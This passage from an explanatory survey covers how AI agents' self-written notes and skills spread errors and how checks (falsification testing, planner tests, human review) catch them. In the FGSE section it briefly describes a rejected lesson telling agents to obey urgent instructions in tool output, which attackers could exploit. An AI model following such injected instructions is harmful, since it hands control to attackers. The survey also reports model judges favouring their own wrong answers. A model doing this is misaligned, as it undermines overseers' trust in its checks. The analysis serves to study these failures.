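Fifteen verified notes lower the ceiling to 159/175, or 90.9 percent, and 45 lower it to 159/205, or 77.6 percent. A fixed number of verified notes can't keep it low permanently, because it rises back towards 100 percent as W grows. One true note among 160 is also of little practical use, since a random sample of eight notes will include it only one time in 20.

Verified notes affect the agent more when they arrive early, although the ceiling is the same whenever they arrive. Fifteen verified notes at the start reduce the false share from 9/10 to 9/25, or 36 percent, so the agent mostly reads true notes from then on. If the agent has already written 150 notes, adding the same 15 only multiplies the false share by 160/175, or 0.91. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended with mostly false notes. Without verified notes, it was 47 percent.

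| Verified notes | All at the start | Spread evenly | All at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 27 | 40 |
| 15 | 20 | 33 | 40 |
| 45 | 7 | 20 | 47 |

Each figure comes from only 15 runs on three topics, which turned out to be easier than average. But the schedules ranked in the same order in a later test, with 220 runs per schedule at each of three budgets, so the advantage of early verification seems real. For the kettle shop, this would mean having a person check the first few notes on each subject instead of auditing the stored notes once a year.

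Chen and colleagues also tried a consistency filter, which saved an answer only if it agreed with the majority of the notes the model had just read. With all five models, the filter helped or made no difference when one note in ten was false at the start, but did harm or made no difference when nine in ten were. On seven new topics, three models ended with an average of 73, 75 and 93 percent of their notes false without the filter. With it, all three ended at 99.4 percent, because the filter accepted the majority's false figure and rejected corrections. This filter is about as simple as a filter can be, and the next section covers better ones.

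Labelling each note with its origin cut one model's chance of copying an error from 80 to 22 percent but raised another's from 31 to 58 percent. In the Veramoor test described earlier, labels helped because they showed how good the evidence was. Knowing that an agent wrote a note is much less useful when the agent's notes are right about as often as other notes. Chen and colleagues also replaced one of the eight notes with the agent's own previous answer. When most of the store was false, one model did worse and the other four did about the same as before.

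Real stores differ from this one in ways that could change the results. Many systems overwrite or delete notes, so the ceiling no longer applies, and true notes can disappear along with false ones. Most also search for relevant notes instead of picking them at random. When Chen and colleagues ranked notes by their embeddings, the share of runs that ended with mostly false notes fell from 53 to 3 percent if one note in ten was false at the start, but rose from 93 to 100 percent if nine in ten were.

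The question didn't contain the figure, so the search couldn't separate true notes from false ones. It returned the same eight notes nearly every time, and the store moved towards whichever answer those notes supported. This test covered only two models with ten topics each, but it suggests that random selection overstates the danger to a mostly correct store.

### Errors that return through an agent's behaviour

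In these experiments the model copied a false note directly, so deleting every false note would have stopped the error. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a less direct route, which they call "error reproduction":

old note → behaviour → trajectory → new note

Suppose a note at the kettle shop wrongly says that customers have 45 days to get a refund for faulty goods. An agent reads it and refuses a refund on day 50. A writer agent later reads that trajectory, without seeing the old note, and writes "Refuse refunds for faulty goods after day 45." A refiner may then find and delete the original note, but the new note and the trajectory remain, and another writer could later draw the same lesson from the trajectory.

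*Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) uses the term "self-confirmation trap" for a lesson in which an agent endorses a mistake it has already made. In its example, an agent tries to pay for changes to a reservation with travel certificates, which isn't allowed, and the payment fails. The agent decides that it took the steps in the wrong order and saves advice to reorder them and try again, still with the certificates.

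A case counts as the trap only if the task's rules or feedback show that the action was wrong and the saved lesson recommends or justifies that action. An accurate record of the failure doesn't count, and neither does a new mistake that the writer introduces. The agent needn't have read a false note beforehand, so the trap can start or continue the chain that Wang and colleagues describe.

Their remedy, Anti-Persistence, keeps trajectories and their outcomes but no lessons. For each new task, the system looks up similar past attempts and does one of four things with them:

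- give them to the agent as they are
- extract useful patterns of action from the successes
- write a general strategy based on the successes
- write warnings based on the failures

The agent uses the resulting guidance once, and the system then discards it. To pick an option m, the system looks at up to ten similar past tasks and, once it has tried every option a few times, usually takes the one with the highest value of

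r(m) + 0.5·√(ln N / nₘ)

Here r(m) is the option's average reward on those tasks, with more weight on the most similar and most recent. N is the number of tasks and nₘ is how many of them used option m. The second term favours options the system has tried less often. A success earns a reward of 1, minus 0.05 if writing the guidance took an extra call to the model.

Wang and colleagues tested this on ALFWorld, WebShop (a simulated web shop) and ScienceWorld (school-level science tasks in a text game). They ran each system through ten rounds of 50 training tasks, then froze its memory and tested the system on separate tasks. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over the three benchmarks.

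| What the system keeps | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Gemma 4 31B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.0 | 44.5 | 53.4 | 40.6 |
| Rules and summaries ("abstractions") | 33.0 | 52.3 | 61.6 | 49.0 |
| Abstractions and trajectories | 25.3 | 55.1 | 67.6 | 49.3 |
| Trajectories | 35.6 | 59.6 | 65.2 | 53.5 |
| Trajectories, with temporary guidance | 43.9 | 67.5 | 68.2 | 59.9 |

Despite the paper's title, every kind of memory beat having none on average. But stored abstractions did worse than stored trajectories, and temporary guidance did better than both with every model. With Gemma, the best model overall, temporary guidance was only slightly better than storing everything (68.2 against 67.6 percent). Adding abstractions to the trajectories hurt performance most with Llama, the weakest model.

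These systems differ in several ways, so a more direct test compared the temporary-guidance system with and without saving its guidance for later tasks. Saving it lowered Llama's success rate from 54.7 to 26.7 percent on ALFWorld and from 46.3 to 34.0 percent on WebShop. Qwen's fell from 96.0 to 92.7 percent on ALFWorld and from 54.0 to 47.3 percent on WebShop. This is good evidence that saving guidance lowered success rates in these settings, but it doesn't show that errors produced more errors. Even correct advice for one task may suit the next one badly, and it takes up space in the input.

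Another experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that this matters. They had GPT-5.5 check new skills for WebShop and added the approved ones to Anti-Persistence as a fixed set. The success rate fell from 56.0 to 44.0 percent. Because the set never changed, errors could not have fed back into it through new skills. The loss was still larger than Qwen's loss from saved guidance on the same benchmark.

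They also tested the first step, whether notes change behaviour. Qwen attempted 30 AppWorld tasks and succeeded in 23 percent without skills, 40 percent with useful skills and 20 percent with skills that contained a wrong rule. The useful skills helped, but with the wrong rules Qwen completed only about one task fewer than with no skills, a difference that could easily be chance. They did not test whether the resulting trajectories led to new false rules.

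The only evidence on the whole chain, from one harmful note to the next, is correlational. Wang and colleagues flagged a stored abstraction as harmful if agents succeeded at least five percentage points less often on tasks where they had retrieved it. They then traced which abstractions had been in the agent's input when it produced the trajectories behind each new abstraction. In most of the six settings they examined, a new abstraction was more likely to be flagged if any of those earlier ones had been. The largest gap was 55 points, for Llama on ALFWorld.

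A harmful parent abstraction could cause this, but so could a difficult type of task. Agents would retrieve the same abstractions for those tasks and often fail. The new abstractions written from those attempts would also be used mainly on difficult tasks, so both generations would be flagged even if every rule in them were true. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem. They give no group sizes, and it is unclear how the error bars were calculated, so even the association is uncertain.

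Anti-Persistence doesn't completely stop errors from reinforcing themselves either. Its guidance is temporary, but it affects what the agent does, and the trajectory stays in the store. If mistaken guidance leads the shop's agent to refuse a valid refund, the next batch of guidance may be based on that refusal. An outcome signal would help only if it marked the refusal as a failure.

### Errors that survive a rewrite

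Some agents keep a single summary of their progress and rewrite it after every action. Each new version starts from the old one, so a false statement can survive simply because the model copies it. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) calls this "self-consistency bias" and traces it through one episode.

The agent wrote in its summary that it was in the bathroom and that a metal pot contained an unknown substance. In its next observation, it saw that it was in the kitchen and that the pot was empty. It corrected the location but repeated the claim about the pot over several more updates, even though it kept seeing an empty pot. The claim eventually became vague and then disappeared, but the agent never wrote that the pot was empty. It also later got the location wrong again.

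The right evidence in the input was therefore not enough to prevent the error, and one correct update did not fix it permanently. But Choi and colleagues chose this episode after looking at the results, so it shows only that such errors can happen. Their main experiments used a small model with 3 billion weights, and a stronger model might well notice that the pot is empty.

The researchers also tried to train the model to write better summaries. One method trained it to predict a signal related to the task's reward, which was meant to make it track real progress. On unseen tasks, the average ScienceWorld score rose from 45.2 to 49.0, and success on ALFWorld rose from 92.5 to 95.5 percent. Another method penalised large changes in the model's internal representation when the old summary changed, and it helped almost as much.

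Choi and colleagues measured only how well the agent did its tasks, so neither result shows that fewer false claims survived. The same weights also control the agent's actions, so it may have improved for other reasons. Counting the surviving errors would not be enough on its own, because a model that dropped most of its summary at each update would carry over few errors but would also lose its record of the steps it had completed.

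### When a model reads its own answers as sources

An agent may also give its own writing more weight than other sources. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) tested this with questions such as "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" A model answered each question ten times using real web pages. It then expanded one or more of its answers into articles, which were added to the original pages or replaced them, and answered again. They count a question as collapsed when all ten answers list the same names. If the question doesn't ask for a list, they count it as collapsed when another model judges all the pairs of answers it compares to be paraphrases.

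Of 1,528 simulations, 1,216 (79.6 percent) ended in collapse. For the Twitch question, the first ten answers named a range of streamers, and xQc appeared in half of them. After five rounds, every streamer appeared in either all ten answers or none, and xQc was in all ten. When Druck and Smith repeated the simulation, different streamers remained. Popular answers could also disappear, as when the game Half-Life went from appearing in all ten initial answers to a question about the best video games to appearing in none by round ten.

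One self-written article was often enough to start this. Of 101 questions that asked for a list, 3 percent had collapsed before the model saw any of its own articles, and 22.8 percent after one of its articles replaced an original page. Replacing all the pages raised the share only to 28.7 percent in the same round.

Two of the three versions of the simulation forced the model to read its own articles. The third, which was the most realistic, only added them to a pool that the system searched, yet 74 percent of 742 list questions still collapsed. The pool received no new pages from other writers, though, which probably made collapse more likely than on the real web.

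The model's citation rate was 38.9 percent for its own articles, compared with 9.4 percent for other AI-written pages and 7.4 percent for pages by people. This was partly because each of its articles was an expanded answer to the question the model was answering. But when Druck and Smith compared only pages with top scores for relevance, organisation and directness, the rates were still 38.2 percent for the model's own articles and 13.3 percent for the original pages.

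In a regression that controlled for eight quality scores, the estimated effect of self-authorship was 26 percentage points. The scores came from another model, and a quality they didn't measure could explain the gap. The experiment also can't separate a preference for the model's own style from a preference for its own conclusions.

A compiled wiki that saves answers, like Wen and Ku's Qing Claw, also mixes sources with the model's own writing. If an agent prefers its own pages there too, a false page it wrote could have much more influence than its share of the store suggests. The notes in Chen and colleagues' experiment all looked alike, so their copy function wouldn't capture such a preference.

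Answers can collapse without becoming wrong. Druck and Smith measured how varied the answers were, not whether they were true, and they excluded questions with a single correct answer. If ten customers ask how long they have to return a faulty kettle, the shop wants ten identical replies. It has more reason to worry if its wiki compares kettles. If the agent happens to leave a good kettle out of an early answer, that kettle could drop out of later recommendations.

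### The difference from model collapse in training

A related problem, model collapse, occurs when developers train a model on text from an earlier model, then repeat the process. Druck and Smith explain it with a die. Someone rolls it ten times, happens not to get a 2, and makes a new die that matches those ten rolls. The new die can never land on 2, and neither can any die made from its rolls. The chance of missing a given number in ten rolls is (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16 percent. In language models, rare words and ideas disappear in a similar way, and the text eventually stops resembling the original data.

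RAG collapse also destroys the variety in a model's answers, but it doesn't change the model's weights, so removing the self-written articles from the search results should restore that variety. Druck and Smith saw no collapse in a control run without such articles. If a model has already been trained on them, a developer can't simply remove them and would have to return to an earlier version or retrain.

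Chen and colleagues also point out that training averages over a whole body of text, whereas their agent read eight notes at a time. One unlucky draw of notes could therefore influence the notes that followed, so two runs of the same model could end up at opposite extremes. An average over many stores is therefore a poor guide to any one of them.

Developers can often prevent model collapse by keeping the original human text and adding the generated text to it, because they can reuse the human text in every round of training. An agent's store may have no such supply, because someone has to check each verified note and the money for checking may run out after 15 or 45 notes. This is why the timing of the verified notes mattered so much in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

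The kettle shop has an advantage because its agents can look up the right answer in the rulebook whenever necessary. There is no rulebook for checking a lesson about which replies satisfy customers, so the shop would have to get its evidence from what customers do next.

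## Checks applied before a note is stored or trusted

A system can test a draft note before adding it to the store. Suppose 20 of every 100 notes that the kettle shop's writer agent drafts are false. A check accepts a share a of the false notes and a share b of the true ones, so the false share among the accepted notes is

20a / (20a + 80b)

If 20 percent of the notes submitted to a check are false, and the check accepts 90 percent of the true notes and 70 percent of the false ones, the false share only falls to 16 percent. If it instead accepts 10 percent of the false ones, the share falls to under 3 percent. A check that accepts true and false notes at the same rate makes the store smaller but no more accurate.

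How well a check separates the two depends largely on where its information comes from.

| Who or what checks | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | A slip that the rulebook passage clearly contradicts | A misreading that the model would repeat |
| Another model | Some of the first model's misreadings | Misreadings that both models share |
| A program or test | A broken link, or a rule that gives the wrong refund in a test case | Anything the tests don't cover |
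| A person who knows the shop | An unwritten rule, or a rule that changed last week | Missing details, and notes nobody has time to read |

### The same model

If the writer and refiner are the same model and see the same passage, the refiner has no new information. It may still catch mistakes, and *VeriHarness* (2026) lists four reasons. Differences between several attempts can reveal a doubtful claim, a checker can concentrate on one claim at a time, it can look up a source or redo a calculation, and it can follow a list of checks based on earlier failures, such as LLM-Wiki's Error Book. A checker that looks something up draws on outside information as well as the model.

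Without such help, the results can be poor. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models answer questions about medical images and then judge their own answers in a fresh context. The models accepted 71.0 percent of the wrong answers. Each model also judged the other models' wrong answers, without knowing which model had written them, and all six accepted their own errors more readily. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of a model accepting an error were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the error was its own. A model that accepts half of the other models' errors would therefore accept 70 to 90 percent of its own.

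Hiding the answer and asking the model to solve the problem again didn't help much, because the model repeated the error or gave an answer compatible with it in 79.0 percent of cases. Majority votes among copies of one model and the consistency filter described earlier have the same weakness.

A narrower question worked better. When the second answer differed from the first, Jin and colleagues had the model identify the smallest visible detail that would decide between the two answers. A fresh copy of the model then looked for that detail without seeing either answer. This overturned 23.9 percent of the wrong acceptances and 12.1 percent of the right ones. At the kettle shop, the refiner could ask "From which date does the rulebook count the 60 days?" instead of "Is this note correct?" The shop would probably get better results, since a rulebook is easier to read than a medical scan, and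 false acceptance was 22 to 34 points lower on everyday images than on medical ones.

Models may also simply favor their own writing, which would be easier to fix. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often failed to correct an error in their own output but could correct the same error in text from someone else. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that this failure rate averaged 64.5 percent over fourteen open models, and that adding the word "Wait" after the error cut it by 89.3 percent. A refiner that receives the draft as a document in a new session should largely avoid this problem.

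A weak judge may prefer its own bad answer because it can't tell that the answer is bad. To separate this from favouritism, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares how often a judge picks its own wrong answer with how often it picks a similarly wrong answer by another model. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models rated selections from a shared list, which left no writing style to recognise. The models stopped preferring their own selections when the author was hidden, but labelling a selection "yours" raised its score even when the label was false. A system should therefore not tell the refiner who wrote the draft. Hiding the author won't remove mistakes that come from a shared misreading, as the medical results show.

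### Another model

A different model might not share the misreading. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this with 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts generated by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 42.7 percent of the errors. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 percent.

Two GPT-5.4 reviews did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may just have been a better reviewer than Claude. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude reviewing alone. Song also found that some of the records for the Claude reviews could not be verified. The errors in this test were planted, however, and a second model might have a larger advantage on mistakes that Claude made itself. Even the mixed pair missed more than 40% of the errors.

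Models from different developers also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among models from the same developer and among more accurate models, so a stronger model isn't necessarily a more independent checker. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made forecasts on 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with usually 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

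*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can weaken a majority vote. When several models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer, but a majority vote was right on 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. Shared assumptions about what return policies usually say could cause the same problem in a vote on the shop's rulebook.

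*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that both models and people had more trouble spotting a missing step in an argument than a contradiction or an invented claim. The note "Faulty goods: 60 days" has this kind of error, since it contains nothing false but leaves something out.

### A program that uses the note

A program can sometimes test a note by using it. In *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning*, Liu, Kong and colleagues (2026) had models write reference knowledge for a symbolic planner, a conventional program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. The planner needs a domain model, which lists what must be true before each action and what the action changes. For example, a robot can pick up a ball only if its gripper is free, and afterwards the gripper is full.

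In LLM-DMGR, a language model writes a domain model one action at a time. Ordinary code checks the syntax, and a language model looks for inconsistencies, such as "tile-clear" and "tile-free" as two names for the same thing. Planners then try to solve one practice problem with the complete domain model. If none finds a plan, two agents analyse the planners' error reports and debate what to change, and the language model that wrote the domain model tries again, up to three times. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in ten domains, each with ten problems that were not used in writing the domain model.

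| Method | DeepSeek-v4-flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One direct draft | 53 | 71 |
| Direct drafts, revised using planner errors | 66 | 77 |
| One draft with step-by-step reasoning | 86 | 84 |
| The same, then three rounds of self-criticism | 83 | 86 |
| LLM-DMGR without the planner test | 90 | 90 |
| LLM-DMGR | 95 | 93 |

Self-criticism made almost no difference, while the planner test added three to five points. Feedback from planner errors alone left many problems unsolved, probably because "no plan found" doesn't identify the faulty line. *Honest Lying* similarly attributes Reflexion's false diagnoses to bare failure messages.

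Most of the unsolved problems were in Barman, the most complex domain. LLM-DMGR solved 47 and 33 percent of the problems there with the planner test and 30 and 7 percent without it, while the other methods in the table solved none. GPT-5-mini's domain models for Barman contained more than 90 percent of the correct conditions and effects, so a few mistakes were enough to make most plans fail.

The planner test can also miss omitted preconditions. If the writer forgets that the gripper must be free, planning becomes easier and the test still passes. The evaluation has the same weakness because it counts a problem as solved when the planner finds any plan under the generated model. This probably didn't inflate the scores much, since the generated models contained 98 to 99 percent of the correct preconditions on average. But in the Movie domain, the models lacked 15 percent of the effects and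 the planner still found a plan for every problem.

### Testing where a lesson might fail

One practice problem can't show that a lesson is too broad. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, had an agent write a lesson after each task and then compared the agent with and without it on four groups of cases:

- the original task and slight variations of it
- "near" cases, which need the same behaviour in a different setting
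- "boundary" cases, which look similar but need different behaviour
- "archived" cases, which the agent could already solve

Many lessons helped with similar cases but did harm on boundary cases, and broad lessons without clear conditions did the most harm. Errors accumulated when the agent stored every lesson that had improved results on the original task. At the kettle shop, the lesson "Marks on a kettle are not a fault" would help with the next email about limescale, but it would do harm if a customer wrote about rust, or about a dent, which the agent handled correctly before it had the lesson.

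Tang and colleagues propose falsification-gated self-evolution (FGSE), which treats each lesson as a hypothesis and tries to refute it. A model first rewrites the lesson as a record with four fields: when the lesson applies, what the agent should do, the expected effect and the program that checks it. In one example, the lesson applies when a user wants a return flight and has given both dates. The agent should select a return trip and fill in both dates, the expected effect is a search that contains them, and the program checks the booking database.

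The agent then uses the lesson temporarily on 8 target cases where it should help, 16 cases chosen to expose overgeneralisation and 16 archived cases. Let Δ be the score with the lesson minus the score without it. The system stores the lesson only if all three conditions hold:

- the average Δ on target cases is at least 0.03
- the lesson fails in at most 5 percent of the overgeneralisation cases, where a drop in score or a missing expected effect counts as a failure
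- the average loss on archived cases is at most 0.01, with gains counted as zero

One failure in 16 is 6.25 percent, so a single failure blocks a lesson. Passing is less conclusive, because a lesson that fails in 10 percent of such cases would still pass all 16 about 19 percent of the time (0.9¹⁶).

If the failures have something in common, the system narrows the lesson's conditions once and tests it again. One lesson was to edit the existing calendar event whenever a request mentioned "reschedule". It raised the target score by 10.4 points but failed in 3 of 16 cases, including requests to create a second event. The narrower version applied only when there was exactly one matching event and the user wanted to change its time, and it raised the score by 7.6 points with no failures. The system rejected another lesson, which was to obey urgent instructions in a tool's output. That lesson helped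 on several target cases but failed in 5 of 16 cases, because an attacker could write such instructions.

In one run, the system stored 104 of 380 candidate lessons. It rejected another 101 that had improved the target cases enough but failed in 22.8 percent of the overgeneralisation cases on average. A rule based only on improvement would have stored those too. The stored lessons had an average failure rate of 1.28 percent, although the system's rule allows a stored lesson no failures when there are 16 cases. The run may have used more than 16.

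With DeepSeek-V3.1, FGSE completed 78.8 percent of AppWorld tasks, while the best version of ACE completed 68.2 percent. But ACE's score on one part of the benchmark is identical to the one its developers published, so Tang and colleagues may have copied it instead of running ACE under the same conditions. Their tests of FGSE's individual components are better evidence. "Harmful" means the percentage of stored lessons that lowered scores on separate test cases.

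| Version | AppWorld tasks completed (%) | Harmful (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 78.8 | 3.6 |
| Free-form lessons instead of four fields | 72.9 | 11.3 |
| A model judges the lesson instead of a program | 74.1 | 9.4 |
| No target cases | 74.9 | 8.2 |
| No narrowing of conditions | 75.4 | 4.4 |
| No overgeneralisation cases | 75.8 | 10.6 |
| No archived cases | 76.9 | 8.1 |
| No monitoring after storage | 77.2 | 6.5 |

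The full system's AppWorld score has an uncertainty of about 1.7 points, so the smallest differences could be chance. Still, writing down when a lesson applies seems to matter as much as any of the tests, and it takes very little extra work. Using a model as judge more than doubled the share of harmful lessons, which is consistent with the evidence on correlated errors.

FGSE needs a program that can score each attempt. The kettle shop could build one for refunds if its staff wrote forty test emails with the correct decisions, including some about rust and dents. Building one for a lesson about how to calm an angry customer would be much harder.

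### Whether a repair lasts

A lesson may also seem to work because the agent got lucky on its second try. Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* by giving agents the same tasks again. In their method, Self-Direction, an agent that fails a task reflects on its trajectory and writes up to 24 short examples of better behaviour. It then uses them to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that leaves the original model unchanged. It retries the task with the adapter and, if that fails, once more without it. The system keeps the adapter and loads it for similar tasks.

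Kansal and colleagues took 185 tasks from three benchmarks that the agent had earlier got wrong and had it face each one three more times, with up to two attempts each time. Plain retrying solved 18 tasks (9.7 percent) in all three encounters, and Self-Direction solved 35 (18.9 percent). In the first encounter alone, the difference was smaller, 42 tasks against 52, so Self-Direction's main advantage was that its repairs lasted. Most of the gain came from GAIA. On Terminal-Bench, Self-Direction solved only one more task all three times than plain retrying did.

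The encounters repeated the same tasks, so an adapter could have helped by storing details of the answer. Some of the learning seems to have been general, though, because lessons from easier GAIA tasks also raised success on 86 harder, unseen tasks from 40.7 to 51.2 percent. Two attempts without lessons reached 43 percent.

Self-Direction is a fairly weak check. The agent trains the adapter before the retry, so the known failure shows that something went wrong, but not that the lesson is right. People also can't edit an adapter or use it with other models, as they can with a written note. But on GAIA, reflections trained into adapters scored 10.3 points higher than written ones.

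### Human review

People can supply facts that are in no document. *Mind the Gap* (Masoero, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that finds such facts through support tickets. An agent drafts an answer to each ticket using only the documentation, and a human engineer resolves the ticket. Another agent compares the draft with the engineer's resolution and records anything the documentation lacks.

In one case, a user asked why a long analysis job had disappeared. The agent suggested that another process had replaced it or that the default view was hiding it. The engineer knew that a scheduled update had reset the machine and that restarted jobs had a time limit that no document mentioned. An agent then drafts a correction and reviews its own draft, but a person must approve every change before it goes into the documentation.

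Over 43 days, the system processed 499 tickets and found 92 gaps, more than 90 percent of which were missing information. To test the repairs, Masoero had the agent answer 35 of the tickets again with the updated documentation. Three judges from other model families preferred the later answer in 25 of the 35 cases (71.4 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 55 to 84). Masoero also judged the same pairs without knowing which answer came first and preferred the later one in 74.3 percent.

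The agent had originally been unsure about these tickets, so there was more room for improvement than usual. They were also the same tickets that had revealed the gaps, so the updated documentation could contain the engineer's answer, which is a form of leakage. A test on new tickets about the same subjects would be more convincing. The result also does not show how much the human approval contributed, because there was no comparison with unapproved edits.

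Comparing answers also finds only the gaps that someone asks about. To catch silent changes, the system watches for new code and looks up which documents describe it. This check found nothing during the 43 days, but it covered only 21 documents and would have missed a change in unlisted code.

### Citations and expiry dates

A citation makes a note easier to check, though it doesn't make the note true. If the note on faulty goods cites the relevant paragraph of the rulebook, a program can confirm that the paragraph exists but can't easily tell whether it supports the note. A model or a person can check that by comparing the two, without searching forty pages.

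There is little direct evidence that citations make readers' answers more accurate. Masoero's agent records its sources with every answer, but the experiments don't compare answers with and without these citations. The closest evidence is the earlier finding that labels helped when they rated the sources, as in LaunderBench, but had mixed effects when they gave only a note's origin. So to be useful, a citation probably has to show how good the source is.

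Expiry dates have even less evidence behind them. They make sense when someone knows in advance that a rule will end, such as a longer returns period over Christmas. Most changes don't come with a date. FGSE instead watches how a stored lesson performs. After each use, it updates a violation score:

new score = ρ · old score + (1 − ρ) · V

V is 1 if the lesson's expected effect did not occur or the task score was too low, and 0 otherwise. The constant ρ controls how slowly past violations lose weight in the lesson's score. When that score exceeds 0.10, agents stop receiving the lesson. If ρ were 0.9, one violation would raise a score of 0 to exactly 0.10, and a second in a row would raise it to 0.19 and retire the lesson. Lessons failed in 3.1 percent of later uses with this monitoring and 10.6 percent without it.

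The drawback is that the lesson has to fail first, and something has to detect the failure. If the shop extended its refund period from 60 days to 90, agents would refuse valid refunds until customers complained. If notes cited their source paragraphs, the shop could recheck the affected notes as soon as someone edited a paragraph. Like Masoero's code watcher, this depends on a complete list of what cites what.

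### When a check is worth its cost

Whether a check pays depends mostly on how often agents will read the note. Suppose a share p of drafts is false, and the check catches a share c of those but also rejects a share r of the true ones. Each reading of a false note costs h, and each reading of a true note is worth v. If agents read each stored note n times and the check costs k per draft, it pays when

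n · [p·c·h − (1 − p)·r·v] > k

For the shop, take p = 0.2, c = 0.3 and r = 0.1, as in the weak check at the start of this section. If each reading of a false note costs $5 and each reading of a true one is worth 50 cents, the check is worth 26 cents per reading. That justifies spending up to $52 to check a note that agents read 200 times, but only 52 cents for one they read twice. A check that caught 90 percent of false notes, with the same p and r, would be worth $172 for the note read 200 times.

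Some methods take much more work than others. LLM-DMGR used two to three times as many tokens as a single draft. FGSE tries each lesson on forty cases, but Tang and colleagues found that choosing the cases well saves a lot of this work. With eight cases, their targeted selection caught about twice as many bad lessons as random selection. Exhaustive testing took much more work and was hardly any safer. Masoero's agent drafts a correction in under five minutes, but nobody measured how long the reviewers took, so it is unclear whether the system saves any work overall.

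The formula also leaves out false notes that agents write because they read an earlier false note. It therefore underestimates the value of early checks when agents base new notes on stored ones.

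## Self-written and expert-written instructions compared on the same tasks

The kettle shop could have its returns manager write the instructions for handling refunds, or it could have a writer agent do it. Agents were already being given written procedures in 2024, when *KnowAgent* supplied explicit knowledge about which actions an agent could take. The comparisons in this section are all from 2026, and their results conflict on whether agents can write useful skills. The results seem to differ mainly because some writer agents got to see more than others.

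### What expert-written skills add

*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with no skills, with skills that people wrote or selected, and with skills that the agents wrote themselves. Each task comes with instructions, the necessary files and a program that checks the result. The February 2026 version covered 84 tasks and seven combinations of model and harness. Expert-written skills raised the average pass rate from 24.3 to 40.6 percent, a gain of 16.2 percentage points before rounding.

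Five of the seven combinations also attempted the tasks with self-generated skills, for which the agent had to write down relevant procedures before it started. These five passed 21.0 percent of runs on average, against 22.3 percent without skills and 38.8 percent with expert-written ones. Some of the agents' notes were too vague to be useful, such as "use pandas for data processing" with no details of how to use that software library. On specialised tasks in fields like manufacturing and finance, the agents often didn't recognise that they needed special knowledge.

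This is consistent with the information limit described in the first section, since the same model wrote and read the notes and had no information beyond the task.

The later version of the study has 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and harness. Expert-written skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. In one task, the agent must identify river stations at risk of flooding. Without a skill, agents tended to use simple thresholds or fit the wrong statistical distribution, and they passed 1.9 percent of runs. The expert-written skill named the US Geological Survey's standard distribution and gave the exact function calls. With the skill, agents passed 68.5 percent of runs.

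Agents did worse with expert-written skills on 13 of the 87 tasks. In the cases that Li and colleagues examined, the skill often prescribed a method that was too elaborate or hard to debug. Agents gained only 0.7 points on average on the five tasks with the longest skill documentation, compared with 14.5 to 21.5 points on the rest, but five tasks are too few to show that length was the cause.

The average gain of 16.6 points is probably more than most users would see. Reviewers rejected tasks that agents could solve without guidance, and Li and colleagues chose skills from the top quarter for quality. The most useful skills also tended to contain details that the checking program tests for, such as an exact file format. A writer agent that hasn't seen the checks would have to guess those details.

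"Expert-written" is also a loose description here. The benchmark's rules require people to write the task instructions. Skills must be correct and useful on similar tasks, but a contributor could have drafted one with a model's help. People who knew the task reviewed all of these skills.

### Why self-written skills lowered the scores

The later version of SkillsBench also tested self-written skills, using a new procedure and three combinations of model and harness. In a "creator" session, an agent received the task, its files and Anthropic's skill for writing skills. It had to write skills for this type of task without solving the task itself. A "solver" agent then started a fresh session with the ordinary task instructions and the new skills. The table shows the percentage of runs that passed.

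| Harness and model | No skills | Self-written | Expert-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

Self-written skills lowered the pass rate by 8.1 to 11.5 points across the three combinations. The drops were similar in size, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. In the self-written condition, each combination is missing three to eight of its 261 runs. Even if the averages count these as failures, they explain only about one to three points of the drop.

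Li and colleagues read 12 of the solver trajectories to find out what went wrong, picking them mostly because the results differed so much between conditions. They found four quite different problems.

The solver often didn't use the skills. In 10 of the 12 trajectories from Codex and Gemini, it never listed, opened or mentioned them. The exact share is unclear because the study gives 12 as both the size of the whole audit and the number of trajectories from these two harnesses, but also discusses Claude Code runs. As the earlier section on reading notes described, agents often fail to load skills even when the right ones are available.

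In Claude Code, writing the skill could also take up the whole trial, because the creator and solver worked one after the other within it. On a task that involved exporting a 3D model, the creator made a correct export and checked it, but saved it only in a temporary folder because its instructions said not to solve the task. The trial ended while the agent was still writing the skill. Agents passed this task both with expert-written skills and with no skills.

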